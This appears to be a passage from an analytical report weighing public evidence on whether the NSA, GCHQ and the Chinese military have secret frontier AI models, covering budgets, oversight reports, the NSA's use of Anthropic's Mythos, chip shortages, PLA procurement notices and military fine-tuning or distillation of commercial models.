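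The article is only modest evidence that the agency's AI specialists saw themselves as catching up with industry. It appeared in an unclassified journal, which would leave out a secret program, and in an issue about partnerships, which would favor work done with outsiders. It also mentions in passing that operators of national security systems might adopt a model "developed by the government", though it gives no example.

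In October 2026 the NSA (2026) announced that its "Super Intelligence Security Center", which seems to be the same center under a new name, had helped write guidance on handling incidents during the training and evaluation of superintelligent AI. Staff who advise on this need to know a good deal about how companies train their models. That knowledge would help an agency start its own program, but the program would also need many people who had trained models themselves.

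### Two reviews and a lawsuit

Inspectors general are internal watchdogs with access to classified records, so their reports might reveal more than journal articles do. Inspectors announced the first review of the NSA's AI work in August 2020, dropped it in July 2021 and revived it a month later as a joint project of the NSA's and the Pentagon's inspectors general, according to Inside Defense. They finished it in October 2022.

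The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) briefly summarizes a classified report on the agency's use of AI. The inspectors found that the NSA had taken steps to bring AI into its signals intelligence work but needed to improve its inventory of AI capabilities and its rules for documenting AI tools. They made two recommendations to the NSA and one to the Pentagon.

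An agency without a complete list of its AI tools might have a good small tool that few of its leaders know about. It is much harder to imagine the NSA losing track of a frontier training run. But the inspectors worked before ChatGPT came out and may not have had access to every compartment, so their summary is weak evidence of what the agency has built since.

The later audit covers a more relevant period. Congress told the NSA's inspector general to examine how well the agency was developing, buying and adopting AI to improve intelligence, and what barriers prevented faster adoption. The only public finding is a single sentence in the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), which describes the agency's AI governance as "still evolving" and identifies opportunities to strengthen oversight. The requirement itself is more informative, because it shows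 that in 2022 members of the intelligence committees, who can see the classified budget, were worried that the NSA was adopting AI too slowly.

In March 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, requested the 2022 evaluation and the NSA's recent plans and studies on AI. It sued the following month, after the agencies had released nothing. The ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) lists documents that officials had mentioned publicly, including a roadmap for AI, a five-year plan and a 60-day study of how generative AI would affect the agency. General Paul Nakasone, then the director, had announced that the study was finished in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT appeared. An agency with its own advanced language models would have had less need for such a study, though it might still have ordered one.

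The lawsuit has no reported final outcome. The ACLU (2024) lists it as ongoing on a case page last updated in May 2024. *Parties*, an undated item from the legal news service Mealey's, also reports that efforts to obtain the records were continuing. At least one document may have come out in the meantime. The DoD Office of Inspector General still labels its *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) classified on the evaluation's web page, but says there that a copy is in its reading room for released records. Such a copy would normally have the sensitive passages blacked out.

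### Mythos at the NSA

Much more is known about the NSA's use of an outside model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the model to about 40 organizations and publicly named only 12. On April 19, Mitchell reported that the NSA was using it too, although the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. One source said other parts of the Pentagon were also using the model.

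Bloomberg then reported that the NSA had tested Mythos on Microsoft's software. The agency was impressed by how quickly and efficiently the model found flaws, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not say whether the NSA already knew about the flaws. If it knew about most of them, it might have had an equally good tool of its own, though its staff would then have had less reason to be impressed.

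White House chief of staff Susie Wiles authorized the NSA to keep using Anthropic's model despite the Pentagon's ban, according to a New York Times story that The Philadelphia Inquirer published as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). In late May the government and Anthropic were finishing a classified contract. It left out the demand for "any lawful use" that had caused the break with the Pentagon, and it barred the use of the model on Americans' data. Officials were comfortable with that limit because the law already restricts how the NSA can collect information on Americans.

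In early June the Financial Times reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. They were helping staff use Mythos and adapt it for "specialized applications", according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The report also said that the agency was using the model in offensive cyber operations, but its sources did not know whether the engineers were involved. If the report is right, the NSA has a version of Mythos that nobody else has. The report is the most direct public evidence for the special-access view.

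The presence of Anthropic's engineers at the NSA is also a small reason to doubt that the agency has a secret frontier program. An agency with hundreds of people who had trained a frontier model would probably not need much help customizing one. But the engineers may have been there because Anthropic would not let anyone else work on the model's weights, or because they knew its quirks.

The New York Times gave a more cautious account in August. Current and former officials told the paper that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally, to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Several news organizations have independently reported that the NSA has used Mythos. It is much less certain how much the agency has used the model against foreign networks, because the accounts differ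 and all rely on unnamed sources.

Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on June 11 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and gave the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, as his source. Warner probably misunderstood Rudd. The Economist's defense editor said a US official had told him so. An official also told the Associated Press that the model had found vulnerabilities within hours during an authorized test, which did not mean it could exploit them that fast (KIRO 7, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

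Even the milder version is relevant, because the NSA is responsible for securing the government's classified systems. If the agency had already had a model as good as Mythos, it could have found the same weaknesses earlier. Some may have been old problems that nobody had fixed, but it would be odd for the director to brief a senator on results that his agency had already obtained.

### Losing the model

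On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company responded by disabling them for everyone. This also cut off part of an American spy agency.

Some NSA analysts were told they would lose access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. One of its two sources said the agency might still have access to earlier versions under previous arrangements. The Economist's editor said the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to test them, had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for defenders, but no longer had access. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

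The episode is only weak evidence about what else the NSA has. Nobody has reported that the agency switched to a comparable model of its own, but it would have tried to keep such a switch secret. The disruption was also short, and it may have affected only some teams.

### A shortage of chips

The New York Times story about Wiles also revealed that the intelligence agencies were short of computing power. The NSA, the CIA and other agencies on classified cloud networks could not properly test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT because those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for data centers with the power and liquid cooling the chips require. Mythos worked better on the new chips but could also run on older ones, which helps explain why the NSA was using it.

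The White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to address the shortage, but Congress had not yet approved it. The White House was also moving $800 million from other purposes to get some capacity sooner. Even with the money, Amazon and other providers would need a long time to build the facilities, because they can't simply convert an ordinary data center for classified work.

This is some of the best evidence against a secret training program at the NSA. Nvidia sells Grace Blackwell systems in racks of 72 GPUs, so an agency with 100,000 of those GPUs would have almost 1,400 racks. A few dozen of them would have relieved much of the shortage. Even if the hidden machines were in a compartment unknown to the people running the classified cloud, the White House would have been asking Congress for billions of dollars to buy equipment of a kind the agencies already owned in huge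 quantities.

Although the request was secret, current and former officials described it to reporters before Congress had voted on it. A program that matched a leading company would cost more than twice as much every year, according to the estimate used for the budget comparison. Its managers would have to prevent similar leaks for as long as it lasted.

The money could make a secret program easier to hide in the future. At the price Jensen Huang gave for building and equipping a data center, $9 billion would pay for 150 to 180 megawatts, close to the 200 megawatts in the earlier example of a frontier training run. The agencies want the chips for running companies' models, but they could also train models on them. By the time the facilities are ready, though, a frontier run will probably need much more power.

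### OpenAI's exclusion of the NSA

Both the chip shortage and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon kept the newest ChatGPT models from the NSA. OpenAI amended the agreement on March 2, 2026, after criticism that it might allow domestic surveillance. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the department affirmed that "intelligence agencies like the NSA" would not use the company's services. Serving them would require a new agreement.

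The exclusion was still in place in late May, when intelligence officials hoped that Anthropic's new contract would lead to a similar one with OpenAI. No such contract has become public. NSA staff may still have used an OpenAI model, since Microsoft had put GPT-4 on a top-secret network two years earlier under a separate arrangement.

In its original February 28 post about the agreement, OpenAI also said that it was not giving the Pentagon models with their "guardrails off" and would not remove important safeguards to make its models better at national security work. If it kept to that position, a contract with the NSA would give the agency an excellent general model, but one that still refused some requests that a model with fewer safeguards would answer.

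The NSA has been open about its interest in more suppliers. Kosiba said in August that "we want access to all the models", at a time when the agency was talking extensively with leading developers. He did not name the developers or say which of their models, released or unreleased, the NSA already had. He said the agency had used AI in various forms for decades, and that the big change was in "what these models can actually do".

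Kosiba's remark is weak evidence for the customer view. An agency that relied on companies would say this, but an agency with its own model might too. The NSA has to test companies' models under the June order and needs to know what foreign hackers could do with them, whether or not it has its own.

At a different conference that month, he said that AI agents were already part of "the engagements we are in today", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Hot competition’: NSA deputy sounds alarm on China threat, AI race*. He did not say whether he meant the NSA's agents, its adversaries' or both. He also warned that the United States could not fall behind China "even for a moment", but that warning would make sense whatever AI capability the NSA had.

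### General-purpose models

Judging by the public record, the NSA probably does not have a general-purpose model as good as the companies' best. The agency kept using Mythos despite the Pentagon's ban, reportedly took in Anthropic's engineers, and lacked the chips to run the latest ChatGPT. Each fact could have another explanation, but together they are much more likely if the agency depends on outside companies than if it has overtaken them.

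This rough calculation extends the one about the Pentagon's purchases, which began with a reader who thought there was a 10% chance of a secret equivalent and ended with 764 imaginary worlds, 44 of which contained one. Suppose the model belongs to the NSA in 30 of those 44, and that the NSA's conduct in 2026 was 70% likely if it had no such model and 30% likely if it did, because it might still have wanted Mythos for comparison or as a cover. Nine of the 30 worlds would then remain, along with about 10 in which another agency has the model and 504 in which nobody does. The reader's estimate would fall from just under 6% to about 3.6%.

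Someone who thinks the NSA would have behaved the same way if it had its own model has no reason to change their estimate. But they would need to explain the chip shortage, which would have been strange and expensive to fake.

The evidence supports the special-access view much more strongly. If the Financial Times is right, the NSA already has a customized version of a leading company's model, and nobody outside the agency knows what that model can do once connected to the agency's intercepts and hacking tools.

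### Code-breaking, translation and speech

The public knows far less about the NSA's narrow systems. In its request for records, the ACLU (2024) noted that officials had publicly described using AI to identify speakers, transcribe speech, summarize intelligence and detect threats to critical infrastructure. These descriptions don't indicate how well the systems work. The most detailed information still comes from Snowden's documents, which are more than 13 years old.

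Speech recognition is a likely place for a hidden lead because the NSA has so much data. In 2014 The Intercept reported that the agency was recording almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and storing the audio for up to 30 days. If the recordings came to five minutes a day for each of the country's roughly 370,000 people, a month's worth would be more than 900,000 hours, compared with the 680,000 hours that OpenAI used to train Whisper. Most of the calls would have had no transcripts, but researchers have since found ways to learn a great deal from recordings without them. The NSA could have trained an excellent model on calls like these with a modest number of chips, but it is unknown whether it did.

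The NSA is less likely to be ahead in translating common languages, because companies have vast amounts of text to train on and strong commercial reasons to translate well. Its advantage would be in languages and dialects that people mostly speak and seldom write online, and in the slang and code words of particular groups. It also employs linguists who can correct a model's mistakes.

Imbordino's comments suggest that the agency is still trying to work out how to combine all this material and is not far ahead. In September 2026 he said it was "looking at how to use an AI" to sort much more of its data. He expected that analysts would soon evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than with current methods, which can take days or weeks. He was speaking in public, however, and a director of cybersecurity may not know about every tool on the intelligence side.

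Code-breaking is the hardest case to judge. The NSA may have machine-learning tools that recognize weaknesses in particular ciphers or devices, and such tools would leave almost no public trace. In 2026, however, companies used general-purpose models to find new attacks on cryptography. If those models are now the best tools for finding such attacks, a narrow system built a few years ago might give the agency little advantage.

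The NSA could respond by training a company's model, or an open-weight one, on its own unpublished mathematics. The agency has been collecting secret results on codes since its founding in 1952, and no company has a comparable collection. A model trained on it might find attacks that both the agency's mathematicians and the companies' models would miss. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done this, but the work would take so few chips and staff that it probably wouldn't leave any.

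## What is known of GCHQ's AI work

GCHQ does much the same work as the NSA with far less money. It has secretly led in both computing and public-key cryptography in the past. During the Second World War its code-breakers used Colossus, one of the first electronic computers, which Britain kept secret for about 30 years. But a secret frontier model would need far more money and equipment than the first Colossus, which Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, built with a small team in 11 months.

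### One budget for three agencies

The British government publishes a single spending total for GCHQ, the domestic security service MI5 and the foreign intelligence service MI6, but not GCHQ's share. The total was £5.21 billion for the year to March 2025, up from £4.89 billion the year before (UK government, *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2024-25*, 2025). In *Defence* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the Treasury minister Jones confirmed that the agencies' shared account would grow further under the 2025 spending review.

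The three agencies together spent about $7 billion, at roughly $1.33 to the pound. Matching a leading AI company's research and training would cost an estimated $23 billion a year, more than three times as much. Staying one year behind would cost $5.5 billion, about four fifths of the three agencies' spending. GCHQ could perhaps afford to stay two years behind, but free open-weight models would be better than the ones it built.

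Buying the equipment would be harder still. The three agencies' capital spending, which covers buildings and machines, was £1.39 billion. A 200-megawatt site would cost $10 billion to $12 billion at the price Jensen Huang gave, or five to six years of that spending.

The defense ministry has a much larger budget, around £60 billion a year, and British governments have hidden a large project in it before. In the 1970s they secretly upgraded the warheads of Britain's Polaris nuclear missiles under a program called Chevaline. Most members of Parliament learned of it only in January 1980, when the defense secretary announced that it would cost £1 billion. That is £4 billion to £5 billion in today's money, and it was spent over most of a decade. A frontier program would cost about £17 billion every year, more than a quarter of the defense budget.

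A few outsiders can see more than the published total. The head of the National Audit Office audits each agency's full accounts, and the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee may read them. The agencies need approval from the Treasury and the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, for investments above a set limit.

The main overseer is Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose remit includes the spending, policies and operations of GCHQ, Defence Intelligence and the National Cyber Force (the joint military and intelligence unit for hacking operations). Its nine members take evidence from ministers and agency heads.

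The Intelligence and Security Committee's reports offer little on AI. Its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) lists reports on China and international partnerships, and inquiries into Iran and cloud technologies, but no inquiry into AI. The cloud inquiry is the most relevant, since the agencies would probably run large models on classified clouds. The committee complains of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its governance, resources and remit, so its silence on a secret program would be weaker evidence against one than a clear finding from a well-staffed watchdog.

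### What GCHQ says about its AI

In February 2021 GCHQ published *Pioneering a New National Security*, a paper on the ethics of AI. In it, GCHQ described using AI to detect cyberattacks, trace child abusers and map trafficking networks, and promised that people would stay accountable for decisions. The paper came out almost two years before ChatGPT and is mostly about software that sorts and matches data.

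GCHQ's chief data scientist, whom the agency identifies only as Adam C, and Richard Carter wrote about language models in a 2023 article for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute. They compared the models of the time to extremely junior analysts, whose work can be useful if someone checks it.

By 2026 the agency was using such models in its operations. Its director, Anne Keast-Butler, gave the first GCHQ annual lecture at Bletchley Park in May, and ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026) carries the full text. She said GCHQ was "embedding frontier AI deeper into our operations" to improve algorithms, translate languages and find rare items in large amounts of data. She also mentioned "new partnerships with frontier AI labs" but named none. She did not say that GCHQ had trained its own language model.

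Keast-Butler also said that "the days of state-owned supercomputers like Colossus are long gone". This can't be literally true, because the British government has paid for several supercomputers and GCHQ surely owns some. Her point was about dependence on big technology companies, and she argued that sovereignty "doesn't have to mean 'made in the UK'" if a country manages its suppliers and data carefully. A director with a secret British model might say the same to protect it, though she could also have given a lecture on AI without mentioning who owns the computers.

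A month earlier, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told an audience from the cybersecurity industry that the government had classified intelligence, that companies had "the engineering talent to build at scale", and that neither could replicate what the other had (Jarvis, 2026, *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*). He asked frontier AI companies to help develop AI for national cyber defense, because off-the-shelf products would not be enough to protect critical infrastructure. Jarvis was trying to win the companies over, and he may not know about GCHQ's most secret work, because GCHQ answers to the foreign secretary.

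The defense project he was describing became Cyber Shield, which GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes it as a program to build AI agents that detect, analyze and respond to attacks. In July the NCSC asked frontier AI companies, universities and infrastructure operators for help, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026). The program is public and defensive, and GCHQ could have something different for spying. Still, an agency with its own frontier model would have less need to ask the companies for help with its defenses.

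### Contracts and agreements

GCHQ publishes little about what it buys, but the Financial Times reported in October 2021 that GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 had hired Amazon to host top-secret material in a British cloud, to make it easier to share data and use AI tools such as speech recognition. Industry experts put the contract's value at £500 million to £1 billion over ten years, or £50 million to £100 million a year. At current prices, that would rent only 5 to 10 megawatts of AI capacity, which is ample for running models but a small fraction of what a frontier training run needs.

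The defense ministry also buys from American companies. In September 2025 it announced a £400 million contract with Google for a cloud that can work without an internet connection, and a partnership with Palantir on military planning and targeting. The ministry could probably run commercial AI models on either company's systems, much as the Pentagon ran Claude through Palantir.

The UK government signed broader agreements with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July, mostly about public services, investment and research. Such memorandums are not legally binding, according to ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*. The agreements don't show what GCHQ gets from either company.

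GCHQ is also a partner in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which works with universities on protecting AI systems from attack and on the threats that AI poses to security. The government announced the laboratory in November 2024 with £8.2 million of initial funding, about 1% of the cost of renting computers for one frontier training run.

### Access through the AI Security Institute

The British government's best-documented access to unreleased AI models is through the AI Security Institute, which it set up in 2023. The institute is part of the science department, not GCHQ. Leading AI companies voluntarily let it test their models, often before release. The institute says Anthropic and OpenAI have given it "non-public tooling and safeguard details" for some of this work.

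The AI Security Institute used such access to test Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. Neither simulated network had anyone defending it.

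A government that runs such tests learns what a new model can do and can warn its own network defenders early. But testers only need to send the model instructions and connect it to a practice network, so the company can keep the weights and see how they use the model. GCHQ would be unlikely to want a company to see that much of an operation against a foreign government.

It is unclear how much of the institute's access GCHQ shares. Axios reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts "have said they have access to the model" through the institute, but the article neither quotes the statement nor names the agency that made it. Close cooperation would be unsurprising, since Keast-Butler sat on the advisory board of the task force that became the institute, and the institute has published joint advice with the NCSC. The NCSC and the science department also run a center that tests frontier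 models for defending government networks, according to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. GCHQ's defenders therefore very probably have some direct experience with these models, but there is no comparable public evidence about its spies.

This access also depends on Washington. Ingham (2026) reported in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* that Downing Street lobbied for a British exemption when the United States barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models in June. The restrictions ended within weeks. In September Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models until American officials had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're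 American companies."

The White House had dropped the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). For some weeks, though, British testers had less access to a leading model than selected American organizations did. British officials would have had reason to object even if GCHQ secretly had an equal model, because British businesses needed access too. The dispute is therefore better evidence that Britain can lose early access at short notice than evidence of what GCHQ has.

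### Isambard-AI and a British frontier run

Britain's most powerful public AI computer is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. It has 5,448 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, about twice as many as Venado at Los Alamos. With those chips, the example frontier run for late 2026 would take about 23 years.

The government plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Twenty machines like Isambard-AI would still need almost 14 months for the same run, and by 2030 frontier runs will be far larger.

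Private sites offer more capacity. In September 2025 Microsoft announced what it called Britain's largest supercomputer, with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips, at Loughton near London. A secret site for the example run would need about four times as many chips. GCHQ might rent capacity abroad instead, but it would then have to trust a foreign company, and probably a foreign government, to keep the project secret.

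Britain is one of the few countries where an agency could find a team that knows how to train a frontier model. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Jarvis said that Anthropic was expanding its British operations to 800 employees. But nearly all the researchers with this knowledge work for American-owned companies that pay far more than the civil service, and if a few hundred of them left, it would be even more noticeable in London than in San Francisco.

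An independent British frontier model is therefore much less plausible than an American one, which is itself unlikely. Cost alone nearly rules out a program that keeps pace with the AI companies. A single large training run on rented computers, at about $1.1 billion, is barely possible, but the experiments needed beforehand would multiply the cost.

A narrow system would be easier for GCHQ to build. A machine the size of Isambard-AI could complete the final training run of a model like Unit 8200's in about ten hours, if the earlier guess at that model's size is right. GCHQ has the intercepts, linguists and mathematicians for such a project, and it could also fine-tune an open-weight model without disclosing it.

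### Sharing with the NSA

If GCHQ has access to a secret general-purpose model, the model most likely comes from the United States. GCHQ and the NSA have worked together under the UKUSA agreement since 1946, and Keast-Butler said that British and American code-breakers still work side by side in each other's offices. They share tools as well as reports. Snowden's documents showed that GCHQ could use material from PRISM, the NSA's program for collecting data from American internet companies, and that the US government had paid GCHQ at least £100 million over three years.

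The NSA could help GCHQ without giving it a model. If Mythos found a flaw in Russian military software, the NSA could tell GCHQ about it. The NSA could also let British staff query a model on an American system. Giving GCHQ a copy of the weights would be a bigger step and would probably need Anthropic's consent. Nobody outside the arrangement knows whether the NSA's contract with Anthropic allows any of this.

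The events of 2026 suggest that Britain has no automatic right to American models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that Trump's June order lets the US government preview models before any other trusted partner. Close cooperation on intelligence did not guarantee nuclear cooperation in 1946, the year of the UKUSA agreement. Congress passed the McMahon Act that year, cutting Britain off from American nuclear secrets even though British scientists had helped build the bomb at Los Alamos. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. It could hardly build its own frontier AI on the agencies' current budget.

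GCHQ could also get access to a secret model through the NSA, but only if the NSA has one. In the rough calculation about the NSA, the agency had a secret equivalent of the companies' best models in nine of the 523 imaginary worlds that remained. If it shared the model with GCHQ in half of those nine, the chance of GCHQ having access this way would be under 1%. The NSA might well refuse, since every additional user makes a leak more likely. Snowden, who worked in Hawaii, could copy tens of thousands of GCHQ's documents because the British had shared them with the NSA.

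## What is known of the Chinese military's AI work

The PLA publishes far more about its AI purchases than GCHQ does. It posts tenders and contract awards online, largely to attract companies that have never worked for the military. Officers and engineers at its universities also write papers and file patents about what they are building. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that one PLA procurement site carries around 25,000 notices a day, though only a small share concern AI.

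These notices leave out classified purchases and invitation-only contracts, which a company may get after doing well on an advertised one. Some notices have gone offline, including the thousands behind one of the main studies, so other researchers can't easily check them. A call for bids shows only what a unit wanted, and the supplier may never have delivered it.

The Chinese military would not advertise a secret frontier program, so the absence of one from its procurement notices is very weak evidence that none exists. Like the Pentagon's purchases, the notices mainly show what ordinary military units have to ask outsiders for.

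### What the PLA buys

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has done the largest studies of these documents. The first, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), covered 343 AI contracts from 2020. CSET judged that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military. The PLA was particularly interested in autonomous vehicles, undersea surveillance and ways to jam American sensors. The study predates ChatGPT, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

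McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found 1,560 winners. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and drones, won 90. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, almost three quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. State-owned companies still won larger contracts, worth $747,000 on average, compared with $170,000 for the others.

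The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. Renting the computers for the example frontier run would cost more than twice that total, about $1.3 billion at the price OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle. The PLA can afford such a run, since China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military, but it did not buy one through these contracts.

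*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from CSET, covers more than 9,000 calls for bids from the same two years, none of them for a major weapons system. Most of the budgets were small, and many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver, which suggests that the PLA was trying out prototypes. Units asked for software to track ships and submarines, advise commanders, make and detect deepfakes, and monitor people's phones.

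One PLA unit wanted AI to test the strength of various ciphers. Probasco and colleagues think one of the ciphers was MISTY1, which the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013, and they suspect the PLA may want to decrypt old messages it has intercepted. Like the submarine tracking, this is narrow work in which the PLA could be ahead without outsiders noticing.

Suppliers' claims about such systems warrant some skepticism. In early 2026 a Chinese company called Jing'an claimed that it had tracked more than 100 American warships in a few days by cross-checking ship and flight data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American officials and former analysts doubted Chinese companies could penetrate stealth communications but worried about the intent.

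### ChatBIT and borrowed models

The best-known Chinese military language model is ChatBIT. Its developers, from two institutes of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences and two civilian universities, described it in a Chinese journal in June 2024. Haver (2025) found in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, that they had started from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. They intended it to help gather and analyze intelligence from public sources.

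James Pomfret and Jessie Pang brought ChatBIT to wide attention in a Reuters report that November. They wrote that the researchers had fine-tuned it on about 100,000 military dialogues. If each dialogue was 1,000 tokens long, a single H100 could process them all in about five and a half hours. Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, called that amount of data a "drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train a large model.

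According to Reuters, the researchers said that ChatBIT beat some models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they had measured this. In the same paper, they warned that existing language models made up too many facts to be used directly for intelligence work. Meta's license prohibited military use at the time, and the company called the PLA's use unauthorized, but it had no practical way to stop people who had already downloaded the weights from using them.

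ChatBIT shows that some military researchers could adapt a modest foreign model in 2024. It is weak evidence against the existence of a better secret model, because a team with such a model would be very unlikely to describe that model in a journal.

Other researchers have used distillation to learn from American models that they can't download. They send many questions to a strong model and train a smaller one on the answers. Reuters reported, based on more than 80 papers and patents, that Chinese military researchers had done this with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*).

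ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) gives details from the Reuters investigation. PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit in Beijing, needed a model that could work with sensitive software, but its researchers did not trust outside models with classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran that model inside the military's own networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the defense industry, used Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to produce training data for monitoring social media.

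GPT-3.5 was already well behind the best models when Unit 96941 published its paper in 2025. A cyberwarfare unit would have had little reason to use GPT-3.5 if the PLA could have given it something much better. But papers often appear long after the work, and the unit may not have been cleared to use the military's best model. Trevor Koverko, whose company supplies AI training data, told Reuters that distillation transfers "selected capabilities" and does not make anyone independent of frontier AI.

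### DeepSeek on military networks

The PLA's interest in Chinese models grew quickly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year that involved DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). The Jamestown Foundation counted "dozens" of DeepSeek documents over six months, but Reuters could not verify all of them, so a dozen is the safer figure.

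Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that the Jamestown Foundation found. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a computer maker in Shanxi province that builds its systems mainly around Huawei chips. The military later barred the company from bidding for a year because it had submitted false documents.

McFaul and Bresnick quote several more recent notices in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Others come from a November 2026 report by two US House committees, which IANS summarizes in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

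| Date of notice | What the unit wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model to adapt on a military office network | Zhipu's GLM |
| March 2025 | A practice range for cyberattacks | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | 16 H100 chips for research on infrared and electromagnetic signatures | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, and analysis of images and flight paths | DeepSeek |
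| January 2026 | Servers for a command system | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| May 2026 | Software development and AI agents on an internal network | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |

IANS dates the notice for the practice range to July 10 but quotes the same wording as McFaul and Bresnick do, so there may have been two notices.

Every model in the table comes from a company, and all five model families include versions that anyone can download. The May 2026 notice required the models to work offline, which open weights make easy. The developers would not necessarily know that the PLA was using their models.

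Some PLA researchers have criticized DeepSeek's models. Researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defense academy wrote that R1 was too large for small drones and that V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other military researchers complained that tests of the models had used too few examples to prove much.

### Generative AI for intelligence

For her study of military intelligence, Haver read PLA newspapers, journal articles, patent applications and procurement records, mostly from 2023 onward. She concluded that the PLA and the defense industry had "very likely" adapted models from Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, among others. She also concluded that the PLA had probably begun to buy generative AI for work on public sources and foreign technology. Her evidence that the PLA uses DeepSeek in intelligence work is a contractor's claim that it supplied the model, and she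 warns that such companies have reason to exaggerate.

The most ambitious plan she found is in a December 2024 patent application, in which a state-owned defense research institute proposed training a military language model on a combination of spy reports, intercepted communications, satellite images and public sources. If built, the model might resemble Unit 8200's, but with a wider range of data. However, a patent application does not require a working system, and a top-secret system would be unlikely to appear in one.

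In a November 2023 article, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences listed obstacles to building such a model. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a shorter web version of Haver's study, reports that they complained of having too little suitable training text and no language model made for intelligence on defense technology. They also described the difficulty of training on state secrets, which worries American agencies too. The article is fairly good evidence that a leading PLA research center had no such model a year after ChatGPT appeared, though the article is now three years old.

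### Chips and supercomputers

In 2022, CSET researchers found that nearly all of the 97 AI chips they could identify in PLA purchase records were designed by American companies. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October of that year, but the PLA has kept asking for them.

WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) is based on more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a particular chip. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The A800 is a weaker version of the A100 that Nvidia designed to comply with the first export restrictions.

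These counts do not fully support WireScreen's title. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes that the records do not show whether restricted chips reached the military. Some tenders failed, and some suppliers could not find the chips. But the PLA is clearly using at least some restricted chips. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the past two years in which the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven universities close to the defense industry referred to A100s, and 15 that cited Huawei's AI chips.

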